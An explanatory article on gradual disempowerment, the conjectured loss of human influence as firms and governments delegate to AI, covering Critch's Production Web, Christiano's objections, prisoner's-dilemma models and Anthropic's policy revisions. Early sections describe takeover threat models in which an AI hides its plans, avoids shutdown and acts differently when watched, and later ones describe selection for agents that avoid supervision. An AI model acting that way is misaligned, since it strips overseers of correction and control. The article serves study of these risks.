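# Gradual disempowerment by AI systems that do not plan against people

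## The claim and where it came from

Gradual disempowerment is a slow, cumulative and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the institutions that shape people's lives. The claim is that this could happen as firms, governments and media hand their work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), even if no AI system sets out to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the idea its name and its best-known statement. The claim is a conjecture about the future, and because no society has gone through the whole process, the case for it relies on economics, political history and the way present institutions behave.

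An invented example shows how the process would begin. A chain of forty garden furniture shops has two analysts, who need a week to respond when a rival cuts a price. The owner buys pricing software that responds within the hour, and margins improve. The next spring, nine hundred people apply for thirty seasonal jobs. The personnel manager cannot read that many applications, so a screening system does the first sort. A year later, it also draws up the shortlist and sends the offers. When the head of purchasing retires, the owner leaves the post empty because an AI agent that compares supplier contracts and freight rates already finds cheaper timber than she did.

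Each of these decisions made financial sense. Some years later, the owner wants to drop a timber supplier because she dislikes how it treats its workers. Nobody on the staff knows the other suppliers any more, and the shops' prices depend on this supplier's cheap timber. She can still order the change, but she has to ask the software what it would cost and whether the company would survive it.

What she did is called delegation, which means handing an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle. Her pricing software is narrow, meaning it does one kind of task, and myopic, meaning it optimises near-term results and ignores later effects. The purchasing agent can also plan tasks, meaning it can order the steps of an assigned job, but it has no aim against anyone. Nothing in the story requires a more ambitious system than this agent.

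The better-known worry about AI is a takeover. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an early version in which someone asks a superintelligent system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains that such stories usually rest on two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, are useful for very different goals. An AI with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore have reason to push people aside.

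To succeed against people who can still switch it off, such a system needs long-term aims, because a machine concerned only with today's task gains nothing from having power next year. It also needs some awareness that it is an AI, that people train and test it, and of when they are watching. And it has to be able to hide what it is doing until it is too late for people to resist. A strategic planner is a system that works out and follows a multi-step plan to gain power against people's wishes, hiding the plan if necessary. The takeover story depends on a strategic planner but the furniture company's story does not, which is why Kulveit and colleagues describe their scenario as one "without any coordinated power-seeking". 80,000 Hours makes the same distinction in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, written for readers choosing a career, and says the danger could remain even if engineers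 succeed in preventing AI systems from scheming.

### Influence, alignment and two degrees of loss

Human influence means people's power to make an institution act differently when they want it to. People can live comfortably without it. For example, a pensioner with a generous income but no vote has little influence over the state that pays her.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines, and call a system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. Explicit alignment comes from people deliberately steering institutions by voting, buying, striking or suing. Implicit alignment arises because institutions cannot function without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, which is part of why they serve people. A café has coffee ready for its customers because they have money, and they have money mostly because somebody needs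 their work. A government has to be careful how it treats the population from which it recruits police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Even destructive ideologies have been limited in the harm they could do, because they could not last without living believers.

The loss of control could be relative or absolute. Under relative disempowerment, people may be rich but have less and less control. Wages shrink toward zero as a share of the economy, people live on stocks, public redistribution or a basic income, and a growing part of economic production and decision-making has no connection with them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural effect to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and a wider reach than before but whose cultures are still marginal within modern states. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure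 even basic needs. AI-run firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy is growing fast.

Whether relative disempowerment counts as a catastrophe depends on what one values. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's living standard falls. 80,000 Hours says some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent machine management, but sees the danger in an accidental handover that few people would endorse. Calling absolute disempowerment a catastrophe requires no such argument about values, but much more would have to go wrong for it to happen.

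### The six-step argument

Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas wrote the January 2025 paper with Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented the argument in *Position* at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, as a position paper, which is a format for defending a view. The full conference title states that "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", but the abstract says only that the process "could" lead there. The January version makes six claims, only some of which can be checked so far.

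1. Large systems such as governments and economies broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so. This is an observation, and a loose one. Kulveit and colleagues do not say that the systems are just, and 80,000 Hours defends the claim by pointing out that humanity has grown in number, become richer and come to live longer.

2. Two things keep these systems aligned, namely deliberate human action and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought. The deliberate part is in plain view. How much the reliance matters is an inference from history, since, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, no one has seen a society without it. Oil-rich states that live on rents come nearest.

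3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both sources of alignment weaken and outcomes drift away from what people want. This is a prediction, and most of the argument hangs on it.

4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Such rewards exist: media platforms already test and tune their content until it is harder to put down. That AI will chase them harder in every field is a forecast.

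5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse. The past supplies plenty of cases, among them the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both law and public attitudes. It is a prediction that losses of human influence to AI will travel along the same channels.

6. If the systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive. This is a prediction, and the one with the least evidence behind it.

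The argument also depends on a condition outside the list, that machines become more competitive than people in almost every social function, including decision-making, art and companionship. A reader who doubts that AI will ever replace most human work can therefore accept all of the observations and still reject the conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues call the change incremental because they assume no sudden jump in capability, but a long run of small improvements can still produce very capable machines. The paper contains no experiment that could settle the matter. It consists of reasoning, historical comparison and a simplified model of wages, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

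### Older versions of the idea

Bostrom's 2002 paper contains early versions of both the sudden and the gradual story. He defined existential risks as those that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and he sorted them into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bangs are sudden disasters, and they include a badly programmed superintelligence. In a whimper, a civilisation far more advanced than the present one keeps developing, but in a direction that leads "gradually but irrevocably" to the loss of nearly everything people value. The definition of a whimper doesn't mention jobs or automation, but it shares with gradual disempowerment the idea that humanity could lose its future without any single disaster.

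The blogger Scott Alexander brought automation into the argument with *Ascended Economy?*, published on his site Slate Star Codex in 2016. He imagined a maker of electric car batteries that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program that runs the business. Each replacement increases profit. Then a fund run by an algorithm buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated firms. In this scenario, the economy keeps growing but no longer serves anybody.

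Alexander also raised the obvious objection to his own story. Firms were created to sell things to people, or to other firms that do, so a closed loop without people should form only by accident. He replied that small errors can add up. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer slightly misreads the one below, the last may be doing something far from what anyone wanted. He did not expect any of this to happen, because he thought superintelligence would arrive too abruptly for an economy to grow up around it, and a takeover would come first.

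Gradual disempowerment falls under the general category of structural risk, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. People who worried about AI at the time mostly sorted the dangers into misuse, where somebody does wrong, and accident, where a system malfunctions. Structural risk comes from the incentives around a technology and can cause harm without either. One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

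In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in the essay *What failure looks like* that machine learning could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe" by getting people more of whatever they can measure. In 2021 Andrew Critch coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that stays on course no matter which agents carry out its steps. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe, equates one of its ideas with Critch's process in a footnote.

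Critch developed the idea further with Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies the large-scale harms of AI by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group and whether they meant it. The first category, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm from technology for which no single group is primarily accountable. Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars from the US stock market within minutes, until people intervened and reversed the damage. Their story of a self-sufficient "production web" of automated companies, which people cannot shut down once they depend on it, is the closest forerunner of the 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues, who say that diffusion of responsibility matches their own category.

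Gradual disempowerment is easy to confuse with an account that Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published a year before the term appeared. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which superintelligent AI causes an abrupt event, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems trivial but their combined effect may be irreversible. In the mechanism, which comes from systems analysis, a small disturbance spreads through connected parts of a system, grows as errors feed on one another, and at a critical threshold tips the whole system into a different state.

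Kasirzadeh illustrates the general pattern with a thought experiment set in 2040, which combines several harms that need not be fatal alone. AI-made falsehoods have polluted public discussion, criminals break into homes through household devices, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Kasirzadeh attaches no dates or probabilities to the general pattern.

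Both accounts describe slow change, but Kasirzadeh's society grows visibly more fragile and then breaks. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, people can lose control of their institutions without any breakdown, while output rises, services improve, crime may fall, and the institutions work well. Much of the damage in Kasirzadeh's story also comes from criminals and governments that misuse AI, whereas delegation by well-meaning owners and officials is enough for gradual disempowerment. A government could treat mounting cyberattacks or collapsing public trust as warnings of an accumulative catastrophe, but a country undergoing gradual disempowerment could show excellent figures for growth and public services until its citizens tried to change something and found they could not.

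### How far people take it

Critch (2024) gave the highest estimate of the danger. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he wrote of "an additional 50% chance" that humanity, after developing AI of general human ability, will gradually cede control of the Earth to it in a way that ends in extinction. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points on the years 2030 to 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. He thought the most likely route was that enough industries would be automated to sustain an economy without people, and that pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict would then kill the remaining people. He presented the number as his own belief, and nothing that has happened by 2026 could confirm or refute it. This belief led him to work in health technology, because industries that care for people have a commercial interest in keeping them alive.

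A reader commenting on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* doubted that gradual displacement by industry adds to the risk of extinction. The reader argued that most ways for humanity to die out within a decade already involve technology so advanced that its deliberate or accidental use would kill everyone quickly, long before industry displaced them. This is a strong objection to Critch's dates and to extinction as the expected ending. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that people could lose their influence, because they could live for a long time after losing it.

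Other assessments are more tentative. 80,000 Hours marks its profile "Exploratory" and says it is "very uncertain" about how likely the various scenarios are. It gives several reasons the problem might not be pressing: advanced AI might help people solve it, provided they avoid the other dangers; systems that do not scheme may be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe; good solutions may not exist; and the outcome might not be so bad. It still wants more people to work on the question, chiefly to find out whether the risk is real and what anyone could do about it. Researchers who catalogue catastrophic risks now routinely include the idea. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, lists it in a survey of earlier work, alongside the international scientific report on AI safety. Its inclusion shows that researchers recognise the idea,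 but is little evidence of how likely it is.

By October 2026 the general press was covering the idea. In *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, CBS News quoted Jay Chooi, founder of Robocurve, a company that measures what AI-driven robots can do, who puts gradual disempowerment "on the very top of my list" of dangers. The article uses the term more broadly than Kulveit and colleagues do, counting the decay of human skill and thinking as part of the process. In it, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, warns that people who stop practising a skill can no longer step in when the machine fails. For Kulveit and colleagues, the central loss is power over institutions, which highly skilled people could lose too. CBS News explains the idea with an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose owner has known his workers' families for years and does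 not want to dismiss anyone, but replaces them all with robots because a competitor already has.

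## How competition makes delegation hard to refuse

The hammer manufacturer felt obliged to copy a competitor whose owner may have been just as reluctant to replace workers. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how both owners can end up replacing workers they would rather keep.

### Two firms and one decision

Suppose two firms sell the same goods, and each has an AI system that sets prices, picks suppliers and schedules deliveries. Each firm's managers can either review the system's decisions before they take effect or delegate fully. Reviewing takes time and adds to the wage bill, but managers who review can still change what the firm does, and they value that. The numbers in this example are invented.

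A firm's payoff is its profit plus the value its managers put on control, which is 4 if they review and 1 if they delegate. When both firms review, each makes a profit of 6, for a payoff of 10. When only one delegates, it cuts its prices and takes customers from the other. Its profit rises to 12 and its payoff to 13, while the other firm's profit falls to 2 and its payoff to 6. When both delegate, neither takes customers from the other, but both save on salaries. Each makes a profit of 7, for a payoff of 8.

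| | Firm B reviews | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A reviews** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 13 |
| **Firm A delegates** | A gets 13, B gets 6 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

If firm B reviews, firm A's managers get 10 by reviewing and 13 by delegating. If firm B delegates, they get 6 by reviewing and 8 by delegating. They do better by delegating whatever firm B does. Firm B's managers face the same payoffs, so they delegate too. Both firms end up with 8, though the managers of both would prefer the 10 they would have had if neither had delegated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

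Each firm's profit rose from 6 to 7, so an investor reading the accounts would see two companies that had improved. The managers regret the outcome only because they gave up 3 units of control, which the accounts don't record.

The firms could promise each other to keep reviewing, but each would gain 3 by breaking the promise. Firms that compete year after year have more reason to keep it, provided each can see what the other does and would respond to a breach by delegating permanently. A firm that breaks the promise then gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later year. With these numbers, the promise holds if managers value a payoff next year at 60 per cent or more of the same payoff this year, and most managers are more patient than that. But a firm usually cannot see whether its rival's managers read what they approve, a newcomer to the market has promised nothing, and competition law makes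 agreements between rivals risky. A firm that has let its buyers and analysts go may also be unable to return to reviewing, as the owner of the garden furniture shops discovered.

### Firms with nothing to regret

Now suppose the managers care only about profit, not control. A firm still does better by delegating, making 12 instead of 6 if the other firm does not delegate and 7 instead of 2 if it does. This time the managers of both firms are glad of the result, because each firm makes 7 instead of the 6 it made before.

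The public may be worse off. Suppose that customers whom the system wrongly turns down can no longer find an employee with the authority to overrule it, and that this and similar losses cost the public 5. The two firms together make 14, so the total after subtracting the public's loss is 9, compared with 12 when both firms reviewed. Economists call the public's loss an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision.

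Managers who regret delegating would welcome a rule that also bound their rival, and might ask the government for one. Managers who lose nothing by delegating would each have a payoff 1 lower under the same rule and would lobby against it, so any rule or charge would have to come from outside the industry. The second case is harder to fix, and it is probably also more common, because much of the influence at stake in gradual disempowerment belongs to workers, customers and voters, whom firms don't consult when they buy software.

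### Growing faster is enough

An owner who values control enough can refuse to delegate. If control were worth 11 to her instead of 4, she would do better to review decisions regardless of what her rival did. But her customers can still leave for firms that delegate, so a market can move toward delegation even if no firm changes its policy.

A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows how quickly firms that delegate could overtake firms that review. The reviewers start with 90 per cent of the market and the delegators with 10 per cent, but the delegators' sales grow 5 percentage points a year faster. With continuous compounding, the ratio of the reviewers' sales to the delegators' after t years is 9 × e^(−0.05t). The two groups are level when this ratio reaches 1, at t = ln 9 / 0.05, or about 44 years. After another 44 years the reviewers are down to 10 per cent of the market. If the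 growth gap is 20 percentage points, they fall to half the market in about 11 years.

Nobody in this model plans the change. Every manager runs the firm as before, the software has no aim beyond its task, and buyers only look for a better price. In a real market, some reviewing firms would also copy the faster ones, which would speed up the change.

The result depends on the size of the gap and on it lasting for decades. If the gap were a fifth of a percentage point, the reviewers would take about 1,100 years to fall to half. The gap also has to allow for the cost of mistakes. If one delegating firm in ten lost half its business each year to a mistake that a person would have caught, the delegating firms as a group would lose 5 per cent a year and their advantage would disappear. The model therefore gives no reason to expect delegation to win in fields where errors are expensive and customers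 notice them.

### The Production Web

Critch told a much longer story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" describes a world where many parties, rather than one, have powerful AI. In the story, technology companies sell a management assistant, a program that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use the assistant fall behind.

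In Critch's scenario, the most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this group, which Critch calls the production web, can run without any input from other companies. Within a few years most of its companies have replaced all their human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages. Because goods become cheap and plentiful, regulators cannot show that consumers have suffered, which is the usual test in American competition law. The companies' own directors can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that the web is working against their survival, they depend on it for basic needs and cannot stop it. It uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people die out.

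Critch then changes who does what, but people die out in every variant. In one, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but officials find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The fastest variant takes little more than a year. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and by day 150 automated organisations built with the software have deals with almost every major company. The organisations give away so many houses that hardly anyone objects to them.

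The variants all involve a robust agent-agnostic process. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing the destination. It may even be easier to persuade everyone to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave the group.

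He also gives a military example. Two countries each install a system to detect attacks, and they deter one another by threatening total retaliation. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other, human operators have public orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack. When a system malfunctions, everyone dies in both versions, because the operators in the second only do what the machines do in the first.

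Critch argues that a process like this stays on course because of a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations the way a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. A company that keeps its slower human managers loses business to one that replaces them, whichever company goes first and whichever job it automates first. Critch argues that an observer who knows about the loop can predict the direction of change without knowing the details, but he warns against treating the process as an agent with wishes. He thinks such loops get too little attention in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk.

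One could intervene on the agents, by trying to make every company and AI system care about human survival, or on the process, by trying to reduce the competitive pressure. Critch thinks both are probably necessary. He does not consider all such processes harmful, since a market in which private regulators competed to offer good supervision of AI might protect people and be just as hard to disrupt.

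The stories show how the process could work, but they aren't evidence that it will, because Critch wrote all the variants to end the same way. He also assumes software with real planning ability, and that assumption fails if language models never plan well.

### Would an automated company still serve its owners?

Paul Christiano, who had described a slow AI catastrophe two years earlier, challenged the story in the comments below Critch's essay. He asked why a company would maximise production if its AI systems were doing what its shareholders wanted. A well-aligned company would also automate fully, join the same trade network and produce as efficiently as the rest, but it could then give the proceeds to its shareholders to spend on food, clean air or anything else. Christiano argued that competition may determine how machines invest, but not what people do with the returns. If the shareholders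 end up with nothing, he reasoned, the companies' AI systems must have failed to serve them, and the remedy is better technical alignment.

Critch answered by describing how shareholders would lose control. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to do without them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they tell it to carry on anyway. The system obeys its instructions throughout. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, because every board wishes the others would stop giving up their review meetings, but none can bring that about.

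He added that alignment comes in degrees, and that slight imperfections compound. The number 0.9999 is close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. Errors compound in the same way across Scott Alexander's hundred layers of firms.

Christiano did not accept this. He considered a system that keeps its owner satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants a textbook case of misalignment, and exactly what alignment research tries to prevent. He also thought the cost of looking after people was too small to be a serious competitive disadvantage. Suppose that investors on average save 99 per cent of their income, and that one who wants to live well saves only 95 per cent. Christiano estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives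 a fall of slightly under a third, which strengthens his argument.

Another commenter doubted that governments would stand by. The United States, its allies and China account for a large part of the world economy and an even larger part of the AI industry, so only a few parties would have to reach an agreement. These governments regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and their AI advisers, if honest, would warn them of what was coming. Critch was less confident. He saw a chance of 10 per cent or more that cultures would race to give up control of their technology and that the race would end in extinction this century.

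Critch's last argument was that groups which pursue power without other values would spread because others copy them or invest in them. Christiano asked why such groups would be better at gaining influence in the first place. He wanted a concrete example of American and Chinese manufacturers cooperating more effectively than their countries do. A firm that gave its methods away to foreign rivals would lose to one that sold them. Critch did not give an example that satisfied him, and the discussion ended there.

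Christiano thinks the growth gap in the market-share model is nearer a fifth of a point than five points. Whether he is right depends largely on whether an automated company can stay responsive to its owners without frequent meetings. If it can, owners give up little by delegating. If it needs the meetings and they slow it down, competition will tend to eliminate the meetings. His objection is strong against a scenario in which shareholders lose everything, but it is less reassuring for people who own no shares, because a company that served its owners perfectly could still leave everyone else without influence over it.

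### Selection among the machines

AI systems, like firms, spread or disappear in a market. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection can act on any population, living or not, whose members differ, inherit features from earlier members, and spread faster or slower because of those features. AI systems could meet all these conditions, because developers release many versions, build new ones out of old ones, and drop those that customers abandon.

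Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. Gradual disempowerment doesn't need deceptive systems, so a weaker version of the argument is enough. If two AI purchasing agents are equally good at finding timber, but one stops for approval ten times a day and the other once a week, the second will probably sell better. Later versions will then resemble it, although no engineer set out to build software that avoids supervision.

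People do the selecting, though, and when they are free to choose what they prefer, they can select for obedience, as farmers bred cattle to be docile. Companies that buy AI systems mostly want obedient ones, and engineers can deliberately change a trait in the next version, which natural selection cannot do. But buyers in the position of the two firms may choose the system that asks less often, even though they would like to be asked.

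Critics can also point out that evolution has produced a great deal of cooperation, as when animals help their relatives or others that are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people, because AI systems would have more in common with each other than with humans, and would gain less from cooperating with humans as human work became less useful. His argument is an analogy from biology, and its conclusion about selfish machines is a conjecture. History can help show how much freedom buyers keep under competition.

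### When competition overrides choice

Allan Dafoe, who later co-wrote the structural risk essay, examined that question in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own path and reshapes society. Most historians and sociologists of technology reject it because, when they study a particular invention, they find that inventors, customers and officials could have chosen differently.

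Dafoe argues that both sides can be right, at different scales. Over a few years and within one company or town, people have real choices about technology. Over generations and across many rival states or firms, economic and military competition narrows those choices. Groups that adopt a technology which makes them richer or stronger grow, conquer or get imitated, and groups that refuse it shrink or give in. He calls this military-economic adaptationism. It can happen even if nobody wants the result and most of those involved dislike it.

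Japan illustrates both the strength and the limits of the theory. From the early seventeenth century its rulers restricted gunmaking and most foreign trade, and no rival at home or abroad could punish them for it. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army. The restrictions had lasted for more than two centuries, so many generations lived under them even if, as a determinist can argue, competition prevailed in the end.

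The theory can also become circular, because no case could refute it if whatever survived is counted as the more competitive option. To avoid this, researchers have to say beforehand which option gives the advantage, how large the advantage is, and how quickly rivals can act on it. Monopolies, loyal customers, trade barriers and laws that apply to everyone weaken the pressure to delegate. Delegation should therefore be hardest to refuse where many similar firms compete on speed and price, and easiest where a few firms can watch one another.

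### A pledge that depended on competitors

Competition also discourages restraint among the few firms that develop advanced AI, although they watch one another closely and so ought to find restraint easier than shops do. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on existential risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, tens of thousands of people signed the call but no laboratory paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow. In July 2026 Axios reported a similar fear about competition between countries in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, namely that an American slowdown would give China the lead.

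Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seemed to be an exception when it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes an earlier wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

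Anthropic replaced this on 24 February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a complete rewrite. According to Firstpost, the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in force from 8 July 2026, explains the reasoning more fully. It describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

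Anthropic's new promise to delay covers models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it applies in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments and it has not yet matched them. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. In the two-firm game, the promise to delay is a promise to review when there is no rival or when the rival reviews too.

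The rewrite has weaknesses as evidence that competition overrides choice. The explanation comes from Anthropic itself, and a company that simply wanted to grow faster could have given the same one. Anthropic also says the situation it describes has not yet arisen, so it was responding to pressure it expected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thought that blaming competitive pressure alone was an oversimplification but not wrong.

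An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee conceded that it was easy to get the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A reader on LessWrong replied that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The dispute bears on how much the original pledge could have achieved, because a promise can only change what a rival does if the rival believes it will be kept under pressure.

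Four revisions followed between April and July, and none restored the old pledge. In the first, on 2 April, Anthropic made clear that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company used this freedom on 30 November, postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision.

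This counts against the simplest reading of the game, in which a firm that holds back alone can only lose. How strongly depends on how far the delay set the company back. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. UA.News's *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the lost time. One morning's share price is weak evidence of how investors would have reacted to a longer delay.

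Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game, this means that reviewing also earns talent and reputation, which the table leaves out. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company at the front also makes its rivals race faster toward more powerful AI.

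The same announcement contained a more direct test of delegation. Claude already "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development work, a figure that appears in a critic's list of complaints about the company in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Nolan reports that Amodei wants every company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on its own.

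## How short-sighted systems produce outcomes nobody chose

Competition leads firms to hand work to AI systems. Firms buy these systems to get what they want, but the systems can still produce results that their owners or customers dislike, partly because software can be optimized only for what somebody has managed to measure. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as clicks or quarterly profit, and a system can keep getting better at the proxy while its results get worse.

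### From clicks to quarrels

Suppose the editor of a regional newspaper wants readers to find the stories in its app useful. Usefulness is harder to measure than clicks, so she buys a system that estimates how likely each reader is to open each story and puts the most likely ones at the top. The system is myopic, meaning that it ranks stories only to get the next click.

For the first few months, the system mostly learns where readers live. People in one town stop seeing roadworks in another, and handball fans find the match report without searching for it. Clicks and satisfaction both rise, so an editor who surveyed readers at this point would reasonably conclude that clicks are a good measure of satisfaction.

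Once every reader sees news from the right town, the system can gain more clicks only in other ways, such as provoking anger. A story about two neighbours suing each other over a hedge attracts more clicks than one about a new bus timetable, some from people who later wish they hadn't opened it. Training strengthens whatever earned clicks, so the system comes to favour quarrels without anyone having programmed it to. Reporters then notice which stories reach readers and write more about quarrels, which gives the system more of them to rank.

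As an invented example, let x be the share of quarrels in the feed, with clicks used as a proxy for satisfaction. Clicks are 100 + 60x, and satisfaction is 100 + 40x − 100x², because people enjoy a little drama but tire of a lot. Clicks keep rising with x, but satisfaction falls once x passes 0.2.

| Share of quarrels | Clicks | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 100 | 100 |
| 20 per cent | 112 | 104 |
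| 50 per cent | 130 | 95 |
| 80 per cent | 148 | 68 |

Satisfaction peaks at 20 per cent, so a weak system that could get no further would improve both clicks and satisfaction. A stronger one reaches 80 per cent, gets many more clicks and leaves readers less satisfied than they were before the newspaper bought it. Both systems have the same goal and differ only in their ability to reach it.

Some readers may become angrier and click more as a result, but the system doesn't try to cause this because it is rewarded only for immediate clicks. A system trained on each reader's total clicks over several years would be rewarded for that change, which makes it more dangerous and no longer myopic.

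The editor could add a reader survey to the system's target, or limit the share of quarrels. Companies often make corrections like these, so drift isn't inevitable. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the figure she checks every quarter keeps improving. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified angry posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. This is evidence of a gap between proxy and purpose on one platform, but it is little evidence about whether the gap widens as ranking systems improve.

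### Christiano's two failures

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano extended this problem to a whole society. Part I, "You get what you measure", contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the harder goals they stand for. It is easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase a person's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources.

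Machine learning works by trial and error against a measure, so it advances measurable goals more than other goals. People can still reason about what they really want, but their reasoning has less influence as the machines improve. For a while they notice when a measure fails, choose a better one and forbid the worst abuses. As the systems grow more complicated, these repairs become too difficult to make unaided, so people hand the repairs over to trial and error as well, which again needs a measure.

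Christiano's examples of the end state include police forces that lower complaints by suppressing them, and investors whose advisers persuade them that their money has changed the world when it has not. He expects no single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Because people keep delegating and no system has to plan a takeover, Part I describes a form of gradual disempowerment.

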